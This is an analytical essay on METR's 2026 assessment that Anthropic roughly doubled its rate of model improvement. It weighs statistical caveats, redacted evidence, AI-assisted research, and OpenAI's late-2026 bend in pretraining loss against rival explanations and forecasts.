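Through the summer of 2026, outsiders could judge Anthropic's pace only from the models it had announced. Claude Mythos Preview looked like a one-time jump in that record, because the largest models after it improved at about the old rate. METR also saw scores for Anthropic's unreleased models, and in November it concluded that the rate of improvement had roughly doubled.

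### Eleven weeks inside the company

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR, a donation-funded nonprofit, to review its internal data and interview its staff. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR received no payment except free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

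METR's access was limited. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR worked from records and conversations and never tried the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could decline requests and, midway through, dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result. The main public evidence is the AECI, which rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards.

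| Analysis | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, including confidential evidence | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The second row is the most troubling. An index like this places tasks on a scale of difficulty, but few models do well on the hardest ones, so their placement depends partly on an assumption about how difficulties are distributed. Solving a few more of the hardest tasks counts as a large gain if they lie far apart on the scale and a small one if they lie close together. A ratio of 1.1 would mean about 16 points a year, which is hardly a change, while 2.9 would mean more than 40. METR found that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the fit can't show which is right. As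 with the earlier problem of the axis, stretching the top of the scale produces a bend there.

Bot Mutiny gives two explanations from METR for why the ratio is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of the 1.9 is measurement error. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Rivals' high scores would then make hard benchmarks look easier than they are, which would compress the top of the scale and hide some of Anthropic's recent progress. The first explanation would make the estimate too high and the second would make it too low, and METR did not choose between them.

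The old slope is uncertain too. Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger than it is. If its underlying pace had been 18 points a year instead of 15, the ratio would be 1.6.

### The choice of October 2025

It is safest to treat October 2025 as picked from the data, because anyone choosing a change date in August would have seen roughly where the chart of these scores steepened. The date falls just before Claude Opus 4.5, and in April 2026 Anthropic had already reported a bend at that model. The date is also a year before the assessment ended, which would be a fairly neutral reason to choose it.

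Brinsa notes that METR's interval covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. It therefore can't cover the choice of date or the scatter between models of the same age either.

For example, suppose there are eight evenly spaced models in the 19 months before the change and eight in the year after, each with 2 points of independent noise. The standard error of the difference between the two slopes is then about 2.6 points a year. An increase of 14 points a year gives an F of about 30, far above the 8.68 required when the date is chosen by searching the data, so the search is unlikely to have produced a ratio of 1.9 by itself. With a ratio of 1.4, however, F is only about 5.5, which is high enough if the date was fixed in advance but not if it was picked from the data.

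### What the unreleased models add

A one-time jump in the middle of the year can look like a faster pace. Suppose Anthropic's pace never changed, apart from a single jump of 5.8 points when it announced Mythos Preview in April, about halfway between October 2025 and October 2026. A line fitted to evenly spaced results from that year would still rise at about 24 points a year, 1.6 times the old pace. Only results from well after the jump can distinguish it from a lasting acceleration. By October, a model of the same size should be about 7 points above Mythos Preview if the old pace had resumed, and about 14 points above it if the pace had doubled.

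METR's access let it place an unreleased model on the chart at the date when most Anthropic employees could first use it, which brought the record closer to the present. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone were consistent with a one-time jump at Mythos Preview, but that the internal ones are not. With the most recent of them included, the slope ratio was 1.9, up from roughly 1.7 in the system card for one of Anthropic's smaller Haiku models.

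The new evidence conflicts with the older evidence, though. Anthropic's released Mythos models gained 4.9 points on its published scores in the 21 weeks to 1 September, or about 12 points a year. Longer release delays could explain part of the conflict. Staff had an early version of Mythos Preview about six weeks before it was announced. But even if Mythos 5.1 was released twelve weeks after staff first had it, counting from when staff got each model would raise the pace only to about 17 points a year.

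The unreleased models must therefore account for much of the steepness. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a page of notes on the forum LessWrong, dprkay redrew METR's chart in several ways and guessed that the highest-scoring unreleased model, labelled Model 4, belongs to the Mythos tier. If so, the Mythos line rises 27 to 29 points a year, more than twice the rate of the released Mythos models. Refitting the line without Model 4 would be a natural check. Two of the other unreleased models have the same dates as public ones and differ from them by only 1.6 or 1.7 points. Dprkay thinks each pair is two versions of one pretrained model, in which case the unreleased versions add little independent evidence.

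### The redactions and the 80% guess

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to list what was missing, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, acknowledged that the removals made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the missing details could show other labs how to go faster.

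The redactions matter most for judging what caused the acceleration. METR estimates that AI is responsible for most of it, perhaps about 80%. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, points out that METR words this as a guess. METR looked at changes in training compute, hiring, data and algorithms, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But the evidence for ruling out compute is redacted, and according to Cotra, so are the reasons for crediting AI.

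Some weaker evidence is public. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. In informal emoji polls on Anthropic's chat system, staff put their own speedup at about 12 times on average. Anthropic's private risk report, which METR read, gave a central estimate that AI speeds up research by a factor of just under 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. In July, Kwa (2026) had estimated from an eightfold rise in merged code that coding agents alone made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. The estimate assumed new code was as good and as concise as old code, and others at METR disagreed.

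Other evidence suggests causes besides AI. One researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor, and by dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers quoted in METR's assessment mentioned it. Another preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, leaving only the fact that it didn't involve AI. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed, and METR thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025.

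The guess implies a smaller speedup from AI than the headline suggests. If the pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, progress without AI would now be 1.2 times the old pace, so AI multiplies the pace by 2/1.2, or about 1.7.

With the lower slope ratio of 1.4 and the same 80%, AI's multiple would be only 1.3. Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, according to Mowshowitz. So whether METR's result is surprising depends largely on whether the true slope ratio is closer to 1.4 or 1.9.

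### The reasoning-model gain, a year late

nostalgebraist offers a simpler history. When the frontier sped up in 2024, a change that Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put at 90%, the cause was OpenAI. Its models began improving about twice as fast once it introduced reasoning models, and for a while OpenAI's trend and the frontier's were almost the same thing. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024. Their trend bent in late 2025, again by a factor of about two and again with a roughly straight line on either side. Anthropic had been improving a bit faster than OpenAI before either bend, so after its own bend it caught up and took the lead.

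On this account, each company sped up once, rather than the frontier speeding up twice to four times its original pace. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. If large-scale reinforcement learning explains the bend in OpenAI's trend, it can also explain a second bend of the same size and shape at a company that adopted it later. The bend in Anthropic's trend is also visible on the public ECI, so this argument doesn't depend on Anthropic's internal benchmarks.

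Epoch AI's September data fit this fairly well. In June 2026, the record score on the public index was only about 2 points above the straight line through earlier reasoning models, so the industry as a whole showed no clear second acceleration at that point.

One difficulty for nostalgebraist's explanation is that Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before METR's change date. But the explanation concerns the scale of this kind of training, and a company can release a reasoning model well before it spends heavily on such training.

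METR's statement about compute is a stronger objection, but it isn't decisive, because total training compute can grow at a constant rate while reinforcement learning takes a rising share of it. METR had compute figures for each stage of training, so it could have seen such a shift, but readers can't tell whether it did.

METR and nostalgebraist may also disagree less than they seem to. METR accepts that causes other than AI had much to do with the start of the acceleration, and reinforcement learning is an obvious candidate. They still disagree about why progress was fast in October 2026. METR thinks AI had become the main cause by then. Nostalgebraist can reply that OpenAI's faster pace also lasted well beyond its first year, so continued fast progress doesn't require a new cause.

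OpenAI is a natural comparison because its researchers also have strong coding agents. If AI assistance nearly doubled the pace at Anthropic, it should have a similar effect at OpenAI. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong page, argues that figures OpenAI published in November count against METR's conclusion. Researchers' use of coding tools and tokens, the pieces of text that models process, had risen about 900% since July, and code per contributor had risen about eightfold, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off.

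That objection is fair against anyone who equates more code with faster research, but it is weaker against METR's estimate, because computing power limits how many experiments a company can run. If AI helps researchers choose better experiments, progress can speed up even if the number of experiments stays the same. OpenAI's pretraining loss had also been falling faster since early 2026, which suggests that something had changed there.

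### A jump and a steeper line together

METR rejects a jump as the whole explanation, but a jump may still be part of it. Dprkay found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, or about 24 points a year, also fits METR's data well. The main argument for a jump is that Mythos Preview scored much higher than Opus 4.7, which came out nine days later. If better algorithms explained Mythos Preview's score, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too, unless Anthropic had cut back on the compute used to train it.

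Dprkay recognises a timing problem with this version. If using Mythos Preview caused the faster progress, the line shouldn't steepen on the day staff got access, because they need time to learn to use the model and more time to train the next one. Dprkay guesses that pretraining improvements take three to six months longer to show up than those in later training. Starting the new slope ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview gives a ratio of 1.69. Alternatively, Opus 4.5 could have started the acceleration some months earlier.

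The Opus models make it harder to explain the data as only a jump. dprkay's line for the recent Opus releases, which leaves out the Mythos models, rises 34.8 points a year. At that rate Opus gains about 7 points a year on the Mythos models, and Opus 5.5 was already close to the Mythos line. So either the Opus line will flatten soon or the Mythos line will steepen. Part of the Opus gain may be temporary, because Anthropic can train smaller models on the outputs of its larger ones.

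These refits don't count as tests, because Dprkay had a Claude model produce several versions of the chart after seeing the original, and the slopes have no uncertainty intervals. They are still useful because most of the acceleration remains in them. Allowing for a jump lowers the ratio from 1.9 to between 1.6 and 1.7, which is well within METR's range. Dprkay concludes that the pace has now about doubled, but was closer to 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026.

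That last possibility would mean the pace was still rising in October. It also raises the objection, to both METR's estimate and the refits, that a one-time rise in the pace fits the scores about as well as a feedback loop does.

Suppose the pace was 15 points a year in October 2025 and rose steadily to 43 points a year by October 2026. A straight line through evenly spaced results from that year would have a slope of 29, the same as if the pace had jumped to 29 at the start and stayed there. The rising curve is never more than about 2.3 points from that line. With ten models and 2 points of noise each, a test at the 5% level would miss the curvature about half the time. Epoch AI had the same problem with the 2024 bend. So the slope ratio alone doesn't favour a loop over a single rise, even if AI caused the whole increase.

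### A steady doubled pace or a compounding one

A simple growth equation captures Cotra's point that new ideas run out faster when progress speeds up:

g = c · L^λ / A^β

Here A is the efficiency of the company's algorithms, g is the growth rate of A, L is research labour including AI's help, and c, λ and β are positive constants. The equation omits experiment compute for simplicity. Before AI helped much, hiring raised L fast enough to offset the rise in A, so g stayed roughly constant. If AI then multiplies L by ten and provides no further speedup, g jumps at first. But A then rises faster than hiring can offset, so g falls back towards its old value, and the lasting effect is only a higher level of A.

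A lasting slope change requires AI's contribution to keep growing. In this equation, g stays doubled only if the logarithm of L rises twice as fast as before. Dprkay guesses that the number of capability researchers grows 1.5 to 2 times a year. At 1.5 times, AI would have to make researchers another 1.5 times as productive each year to hold the doubled pace. Cotra thinks doubling overall progress could require up to a tripled pace for algorithms, and holding that pace would take a productivity gain of 2.25 times a year. Both figures would be higher if experiment compute kept growing at the old rate.

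Anthropic's staff report much faster growth than that. Their average estimate of their speedup from AI rose from about four times in April to about 12 times in October. If those figures are roughly right, AI's help is growing fast enough to speed up progress further, which is why Cotra treats compounding as the default. Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) within a year.

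The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a related method to extrapolate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) takes the speedup AI gives to software engineers, subtracts 1 so that no help counts as zero, and extends the exponential trend in the result. When the same method is applied to the staff polls, the speedup minus 1 rises from 3 to 11 in six months, doubling about every 3.2 months. If that trend continued, researchers would be about 41 times as productive in April 2027 as without AI. With the range of exponents implied by Anthropic's and Greenblatt's earlier figures, progress would then be between 2.0 and 4.4 times as fast as without AI, compared with 1.6 to 2.7 in October. Even with such a large rise in productivity, the gain in the speed of progress could be modest, and METR regarded the polls as very loose evidence.

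The group's August forecasts had barely changed from earlier ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI. Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected it in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. The main reason was METR's figures, which imply that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. That is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario of AI taking over AI research.

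That is a large revision to base mainly on one assessment whose best evidence is hidden. A steady doubling of the pace of progress would explain some of it, since halving the time from November 2026 to the end of 2028 gives December 2027. But the August forecast presumably already included some speedup from AI, which shouldn't be counted again, and a date well inside 2027 probably requires the speedup to compound.

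The AECI gains expected under each explanation begin to diverge during 2027. The table shows points gained since October 2026. In the compounding case, the pace starts at 29 points a year and doubles with every further 29 points gained, a rule invented for illustration.

| | January 2027 | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to the old pace | 4 | 8 | 11 | 15 |
| Slope of 1.65 times the old one, after a jump | 6 | 12 | 19 | 25 |
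| Steady doubled pace | 7 | 15 | 22 | 29 |
| Compounding pace | 8 | 18 | 31 | 49 |

In January, the two middle cases and the compounding one differ by less than the noise in a single model's score. By April, a return to the old pace should be clearly visible, but compounding is only about 3 points ahead of a steady doubling. By July that gap is 9 points, and data from a few models could be enough to confirm it. Dprkay's slope and METR's would still be only 4 points apart after a full year, so that disagreement may never matter much. These comparisons work best with the largest models and the dates staff first used them, since a new tier or a change in release delays could produce the same pattern as any of the rows.

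Reinforcement learning and AI assistance could both produce a steady doubled pace for a while, so scores alone may not tell them apart. OpenAI's trend is more informative. If nostalgebraist is right, OpenAI has already had its one acceleration and shouldn't show a second without some other cause, whereas AI assistance should steepen its trend too. Once reinforcement learning can't take a larger share of training compute, Anthropic's pace should fall if reinforcement learning was driving it and hold up if AI assistance was. Dprkay thinks that share is already very high and may be impossible to double again.

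Compounding could also run into limits. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the details. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life". The cost of AI assistance may also become a constraint. Dprkay reads OpenAI's figures as showing that the heaviest users' spending doubled in five weeks, to $7,500 a day per researcher at the 90th percentile. Five more doublings would bring that to $240,000 a day, or $24,000 if OpenAI's real costs are a tenth of the list price. If productivity kept rising without such increases in spending, compounding could continue for longer.

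A deliberate slowdown would make all of this harder to interpret. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to improve its models more slowly. If scores return to the old trend in 2027 because Anthropic trains fewer or smaller models, that wouldn't show that the gains from reinforcement learning had run out or that AI's help had stopped growing. Analysts would have to compare models trained with similar amounts of compute, which requires some of the figures on algorithmic progress that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment.

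## Late 2026: pretraining loss bends where capability indices do not

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same set of OpenAI's own code. The loss began to fall much faster in early 2026. This bend is sharper than any on the ECI or the time horizon, and the capability indices show no bend at that date.

### Seven times as steep

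Cotra and Denain fitted two connected lines to OpenAI's figures and found that the fit was best with a bend in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year after it, about seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2% a year before the bend and about 17% a year after it.

At least seven of the models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, came out before the bend, so the steeper line depends on six at most. Some of those may share a base model. Even so, the fall is too large to be ordinary scatter. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have almost the same loss, although OpenAI released them nearly three years apart. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model released between them, was the exception, at about 0.03 below its neighbours. By late 2026, OpenAI had a model about 0.14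 below them.

The figure of seven is much less certain than the bend itself, because the old slope was close to zero and small changes to it change the ratio a lot. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to o3 in April 2025, loss fell by only about 0.004 a year, and the new pace is about 40 times that. The record for lowest loss fell by about 0.017 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and by about 0.07 a year from GPT-4.5 to the latest figures, a ratio of only four. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's own range as four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend.

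Scaling laws would lead us to expect a gradual slowdown. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, explains that loss falls as a power of the computing power that goes into training. A common form is

L = E + A / C^α

Suppose pretraining loss follows L = E + A · C^(−α), where L is the loss, C is effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), E is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and A and α are positive constants. If C grows by a factor of g each year, the loss falls at a yearly rate of α · ln(g) · (L − E). That rate shrinks as L approaches E, so the loss curve slowly flattens even when compute grows steadily.

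To make the loss fall seven times as fast from the same level, a developer has to raise g to the seventh power. If effective compute had been growing threefold a year, it would now have to grow about 2,200-fold a year, which is hard to believe. If it had been growing only 1.3-fold a year, 6.3-fold growth would be enough, which is less than the ninefold growth in Anthropic's example of an ordinary year. So the slow fall before 2026 needs explaining as much as the fast fall after it.

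### Problems with the test itself

Part of the bend could come from how OpenAI measured the loss. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split text into pieces, called tokens, with an older tokenizer than GPT-4o, and OpenAI may not have corrected for the change. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even if a model predicts the whole text equally well. If the newer tokenizer splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would be 0.96 in the new units, and the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would be about 0.05 instead of 0.006. Correcting for this would make the old line steeper and the ratio smaller, but it wouldn't affect the fall during 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

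Training data could affect the recent models more. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, expects some future gains to come from unglamorous work such as deciding how much code to include. A developer that adds more code will probably see loss fall faster on code than on other text. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), one of Kaplan's objections to using loss as a limit is that a company can change it by changing its training data or the format of the test. AI models may also have written some of the code in the test set, which would make that code easier to predict for newer models trained on similar output.

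The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the chart's shape was a measurement artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. A small set is less of a problem than it sounds for comparing models, because all of them are tested on the same easy and hard passages. A bigger problem would arise if the set happened to contain the kinds of code that recent models had seen most.

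OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the loss on several other kinds of text. Raschka would also like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of dates. If the newest models lie on the old curve of loss against compute, OpenAI just trained larger models. If they lie below it, OpenAI also found better methods or data.

### Two years of gains at once

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a page on LessWrong, objects that METR's analysis left out the most ordinary explanation. On this account, OpenAI tried and failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It solved the problem with a model codenamed Spud, in about March 2026, right around the bend. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. OpenAI also had far more computing power by then than it had been using for pretraining, so it could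 follow Spud with several larger training runs. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely true, but considers it the explanation that others have to beat.

This resembles the bundled releases described earlier, except that OpenAI's researchers couldn't use their improvements at full scale until something else worked.

A single release can't account for the whole bend, though. GPT-5.5 had about the same loss as GPT-4.5, and most of the fall came after GPT-5.5, so gw's explanation depends on the later training runs. The timing allows for them, because gw estimates five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, and outsiders usually estimate that a very large run takes three to four months.

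Some improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones, which would make such a backlog larger (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). In Davidson's invented example, a design called mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A company that develops ten such improvements while it can't scale up will measure small gains from each. When it then trains a much larger model, it gets the large gains from all ten together.

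The catch-up account predicts that the fast fall in loss will end, but the date depends on the ordinary pace of progress. Loss fell by about 0.08 in about a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and by an average of about 0.04 a year from GPT-4 to the latest figures. The table shows how long making up two lost years of progress could sustain a fall of 0.156 a year, starting in February 2026.

| Ordinary fall per year | Two-year backlog | Fall per year beyond the ordinary pace | Backlog runs out |
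|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.116 | October 2026 |
| 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.096 | May 2027 |
| 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.076 | March 2028 |

Once the backlog is gone, new base models should lower the loss by 0.02 to 0.04 every half-year, compared with about 0.08 if the faster pace is permanent. That gap is at least as large as the difference between GPT-4.5 and its neighbours, so one or two new base models could be enough to see it. But a fast fall in the first half of 2027 wouldn't refute gw, because the backlog might last into 2028, or even longer with scale-dependent gains. Unless proponents of this explanation say now how long the backlog can last, it will fit almost any result.

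OpenAI could avoid the wait, if it is willing. Davidson describes two ways to calculate gains from better algorithms. Suppose a company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. If the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the second model, the new methods seem about 3.3 times as efficient. The company can instead use the 2026 methods to train a smaller model with only 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match this smaller model, the gain is 2.5-fold, and none of it comes from the increase in scale.

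OpenAI could apply the second method to its own past by training a model with its best training methods from the end of each quarter since 2024, using the same amount of compute each time. If gw is right, the loss of these models should fall fairly steadily through 2024 and 2025. If research itself sped up, most of the fall should come in 2026.

### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic responded to OpenAI's disclosure on 4 December with its own loss curve. Even the slopes depend partly on how predictable each company's test code is, so it is safer to compare each company's new slope with its old one than with the other company's.

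METR added a comparison to its analysis and, according to Techkoll, found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change was less clear than OpenAI's. METR thinks the difference may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling.

This is roughly what the catch-up account predicts. A company that never stopped improving its pretraining has no backlog to release, so its curve should bend less. But OpenAI's backlog can't explain why Anthropic's loss would start falling faster. If Anthropic's smaller bend is real, both bends may have a shared cause, such as faster growth in compute or help from AI, with the backlog making OpenAI's bend larger.

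Anthropic's capability scores bend clearly and its pretraining loss bends faintly. OpenAI's pretraining loss bends sharply, but no bend stands out in its capability scores. AI assistance could have contributed to the bends at both companies, but it would have had to help with different stages of training at each.

### How loss and capability come apart

In Kaplan's comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update (often called 3.6) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the AECI. That is a gain of 10 points in eight months, or 15 a year, which was Anthropic's usual pace before late 2025.

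oaoage gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss but span 22 points on the ECI, which explains how the ECI could bend in 2024 without a bend in loss.

It is harder to explain why a fall in loss wouldn't raise the scores. Kaplan describes loss as a good way to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 was a reasoning model, so comparing them gives a rough idea of how better pretraining affects scores. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower and its score was 10 points higher. At that rate, the extra fall of 0.134 a year since February would add 48 points a year to OpenAI's scores, more than three times the total yearly gain of reasoning models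 on the ECI. Even a quarter of that effect would add 12 points a year and nearly double the pace.

One pair of models is a weak basis for a conversion rate. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 nine months after GPT-4o, and other improvements during that time probably account for some of the 10 points. But the conversion rate would have to be very low for the effect not to show up in the indices. At a tenth of the estimated rate, the extra gain would be about 5 points a year, which could go undetected for a year or more.

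### METR's index shows no bend either

METR's November capability update also covers this period. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than those in the original suite. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially. Kinniment and colleagues also describe the METR Capability Index (MCI). According to Techkoll, neither the MCI nor the ECI has a break in its trend around the time of the bend in OpenAI's loss.

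The longer tasks make saturation a less convincing explanation, because a harder suite was more likely to show an acceleration that the ECI's benchmarks were too easy to capture. But the update covers public models, so it would not show any gains that so far exist only in OpenAI's internal model.

The new tasks also include some that depend on judgement. METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Better pretraining might help more with this kind of work than reinforcement learning does, because no program can check the answers and reward the good ones. The bend could then appear on such tasks before it appears in coding scores. Nobody can test this until METR has scored several generations of models the same way, because a first set of results can't show a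 trend.

dprkay suggests that indices like the ECI could be biased towards straight lines more generally, because people design new benchmarks in response to what the latest models can do. If benchmark designers always aim slightly above the current frontier, the index may partly reflect how steadily they raise the difficulty. But the effect can't be strong, since the ECI bent in 2024.

### Better predictions and better use of more text

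On 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation in a research note. They suggested that models differ in how effectively they use additional output tokens on a task. METR reviews such notes less carefully than its main reports, and the notes don't necessarily represent the whole organisation's views.

Loss measures how well a model predicts each piece of text from the real text before it, so the model never has to work with its own mistakes. On a benchmark, a model may write thousands of words before it answers, so it also benefits from planning, checking its work and abandoning approaches that fail. It can improve a great deal at these skills without getting better at predicting the next piece of someone else's code.

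In the simplest version, the pace of an index is the sum of the gains from both sources. These invented figures are in points a year:

| | Before reasoning models | First reasoning models | Since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from better prediction | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Gain from better use of output | 4 | 12 | 5 |
| Pace of the index | 6 | 14 | 14 |

In the middle column, better use of output bends the index but does not affect the loss, as in 2024. In the last column, prediction improves much faster, but the index stays straight because improvement in the use of output slows down. Techkoll reports that METR thinks the balance between these two sources of progress has varied over time at OpenAI. Models can use output flexibly on both the ECI and the MCI, so neither index separates the two sources.

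This explanation relies on a coincidence, because the slowdown in one source has to offset the speed-up in the other almost exactly and at about the same time. It would be less of a coincidence if OpenAI had moved researchers and computing power from reinforcement learning to pretraining. A new base model may also have received less reinforcement learning at first because OpenAI had less time to work with it. In that case, the missing gain should appear in later models built on the same base, and the index should bend after a delay.

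A limit on output would separate the two sources. If testers allow only very short answers, a model can't gain much from long reasoning, and in the invented example the pace would rise from 2 points a year to 9. WeirdML is a loose precedent. It showed no acceleration in 2024, and Epoch AI suggests its restrictions as a possible reason. Restricting how models work can cause a measure to miss gains that appear in others, but it may also make some gains easier to see.

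### Counting discoveries instead of scores

Loss and capability indices are both scores, and their scales affect where they bend. A count of discoveries avoids that problem. If AI has become much more useful for research, people should be finding more security flaws, proofs and faster algorithms. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR studied public records in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had increased the rate of discovery.

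A change in the rate of discovery can be detected quickly only when discoveries are common. Suppose a field normally produces 20 a year, so we expect 10 in half a year. If the rate hasn't changed, there is a 5% chance of seeing 16 or more. If it has doubled, the chance is 84%, so six months is usually enough to notice. In a field that normally produces four a year, we would need to see at least six in half a year, and a doubled rate would produce that many only 21% of the time. The most important discoveries are also the rarest, so a recent change in their rate is the hardest to detect.

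A higher count can have causes other than better AI. More people may be searching, or they may publish smaller results they once would have ignored. Security researchers often report a flaw privately and announce it only after a fix is ready, so discoveries appear in the count later than they happened. With records of failed attempts, an analyst could calculate the success rate for similar problems.

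A backlog of unsolved problems can also make the number of discoveries jump. Mathematicians have accumulated open problems for decades. When a model becomes good enough to solve a certain kind, it may solve dozens within a few weeks and then run out. The count would jump and later fall back, even if the model's abilities had improved at a constant rate. A lasting rise is better evidence of acceleration, particularly if it includes recently posed problems.

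August was too early for a strong test of the bend in pretraining loss. The change date was only six months earlier, and people need time to get access to a model, learn what it can do and publish what they find. METR's April 2026 study of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, is more direct. It separates human contributions from those of AI agents, so it can help distinguish an increase due to AI from one due to more human effort.

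### Which measures should bend, and when

People often treat agreement between measures as confirmation and disagreement as a puzzle to explain afterwards. Neither is a good test unless the analyst has said in advance which measures a given cause should affect. These are some predictions for the bend in OpenAI's loss:

| Cause | OpenAI's loss | Loss on unrelated text | Anthropic's loss | OpenAI's scores with short answers |
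|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI uses up a backlog | Falls fast, then slows | Same pattern | No related change | Rise fast, then slow |
| AI speeds up research at both companies | Keeps falling fast | Same pattern | Also falls faster | Keep rising fast |
| OpenAI's training data become more like its test code | Falls fast | Little change | No related change | Little change outside coding |

The table omits ordinary benchmark scores because, if the METR researchers' suggestion is right, a straight line there is compatible with all three causes. That suggestion also affects how much the missing bend in the ECI should count. In the earlier example, the chance of a bend was 80% if AI progress speeds up across the board and 20% if it doesn't. With those chances, the bend in loss favours a general acceleration by 4 to 1, and the absence of a bend in the ECI cancels that exactly. But if only pretraining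 has sped up, the chance of a bend in the ECI might be just 40%, and the same two observations would still favour that explanation over no acceleration by 3 to 1. The MCI adds less than a fully independent measure would, because it gives models the same freedom in their output.

The prediction should include a delay. A developer can measure loss as soon as pretraining ends, but benchmark scores follow months later, after reinforcement learning, safety testing and release, and discoveries come later still. However, if a chart places both OpenAI's loss and its scores at the model's release date, the delay between stages can't explain the mismatch between them. Only a delay between models can, for example if OpenAI needs a second generation to get the full benefit of a new base model.

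An analyst who picks the delay after seeing the data is more likely to find a matching bend by luck. Five measures with three possible delays each give 15 chances to find one.

The test with short answers can be run now on existing models. Testers could run GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 on the same hard tasks, once with a tight limit on output and once without. If better prediction explains the change, GPT-6.2's lead under the tight limit should be much larger than the earlier trend for short answers would suggest. Testers would need results from a few earlier models to establish that trend, and should record its slope before running GPT-6.2.
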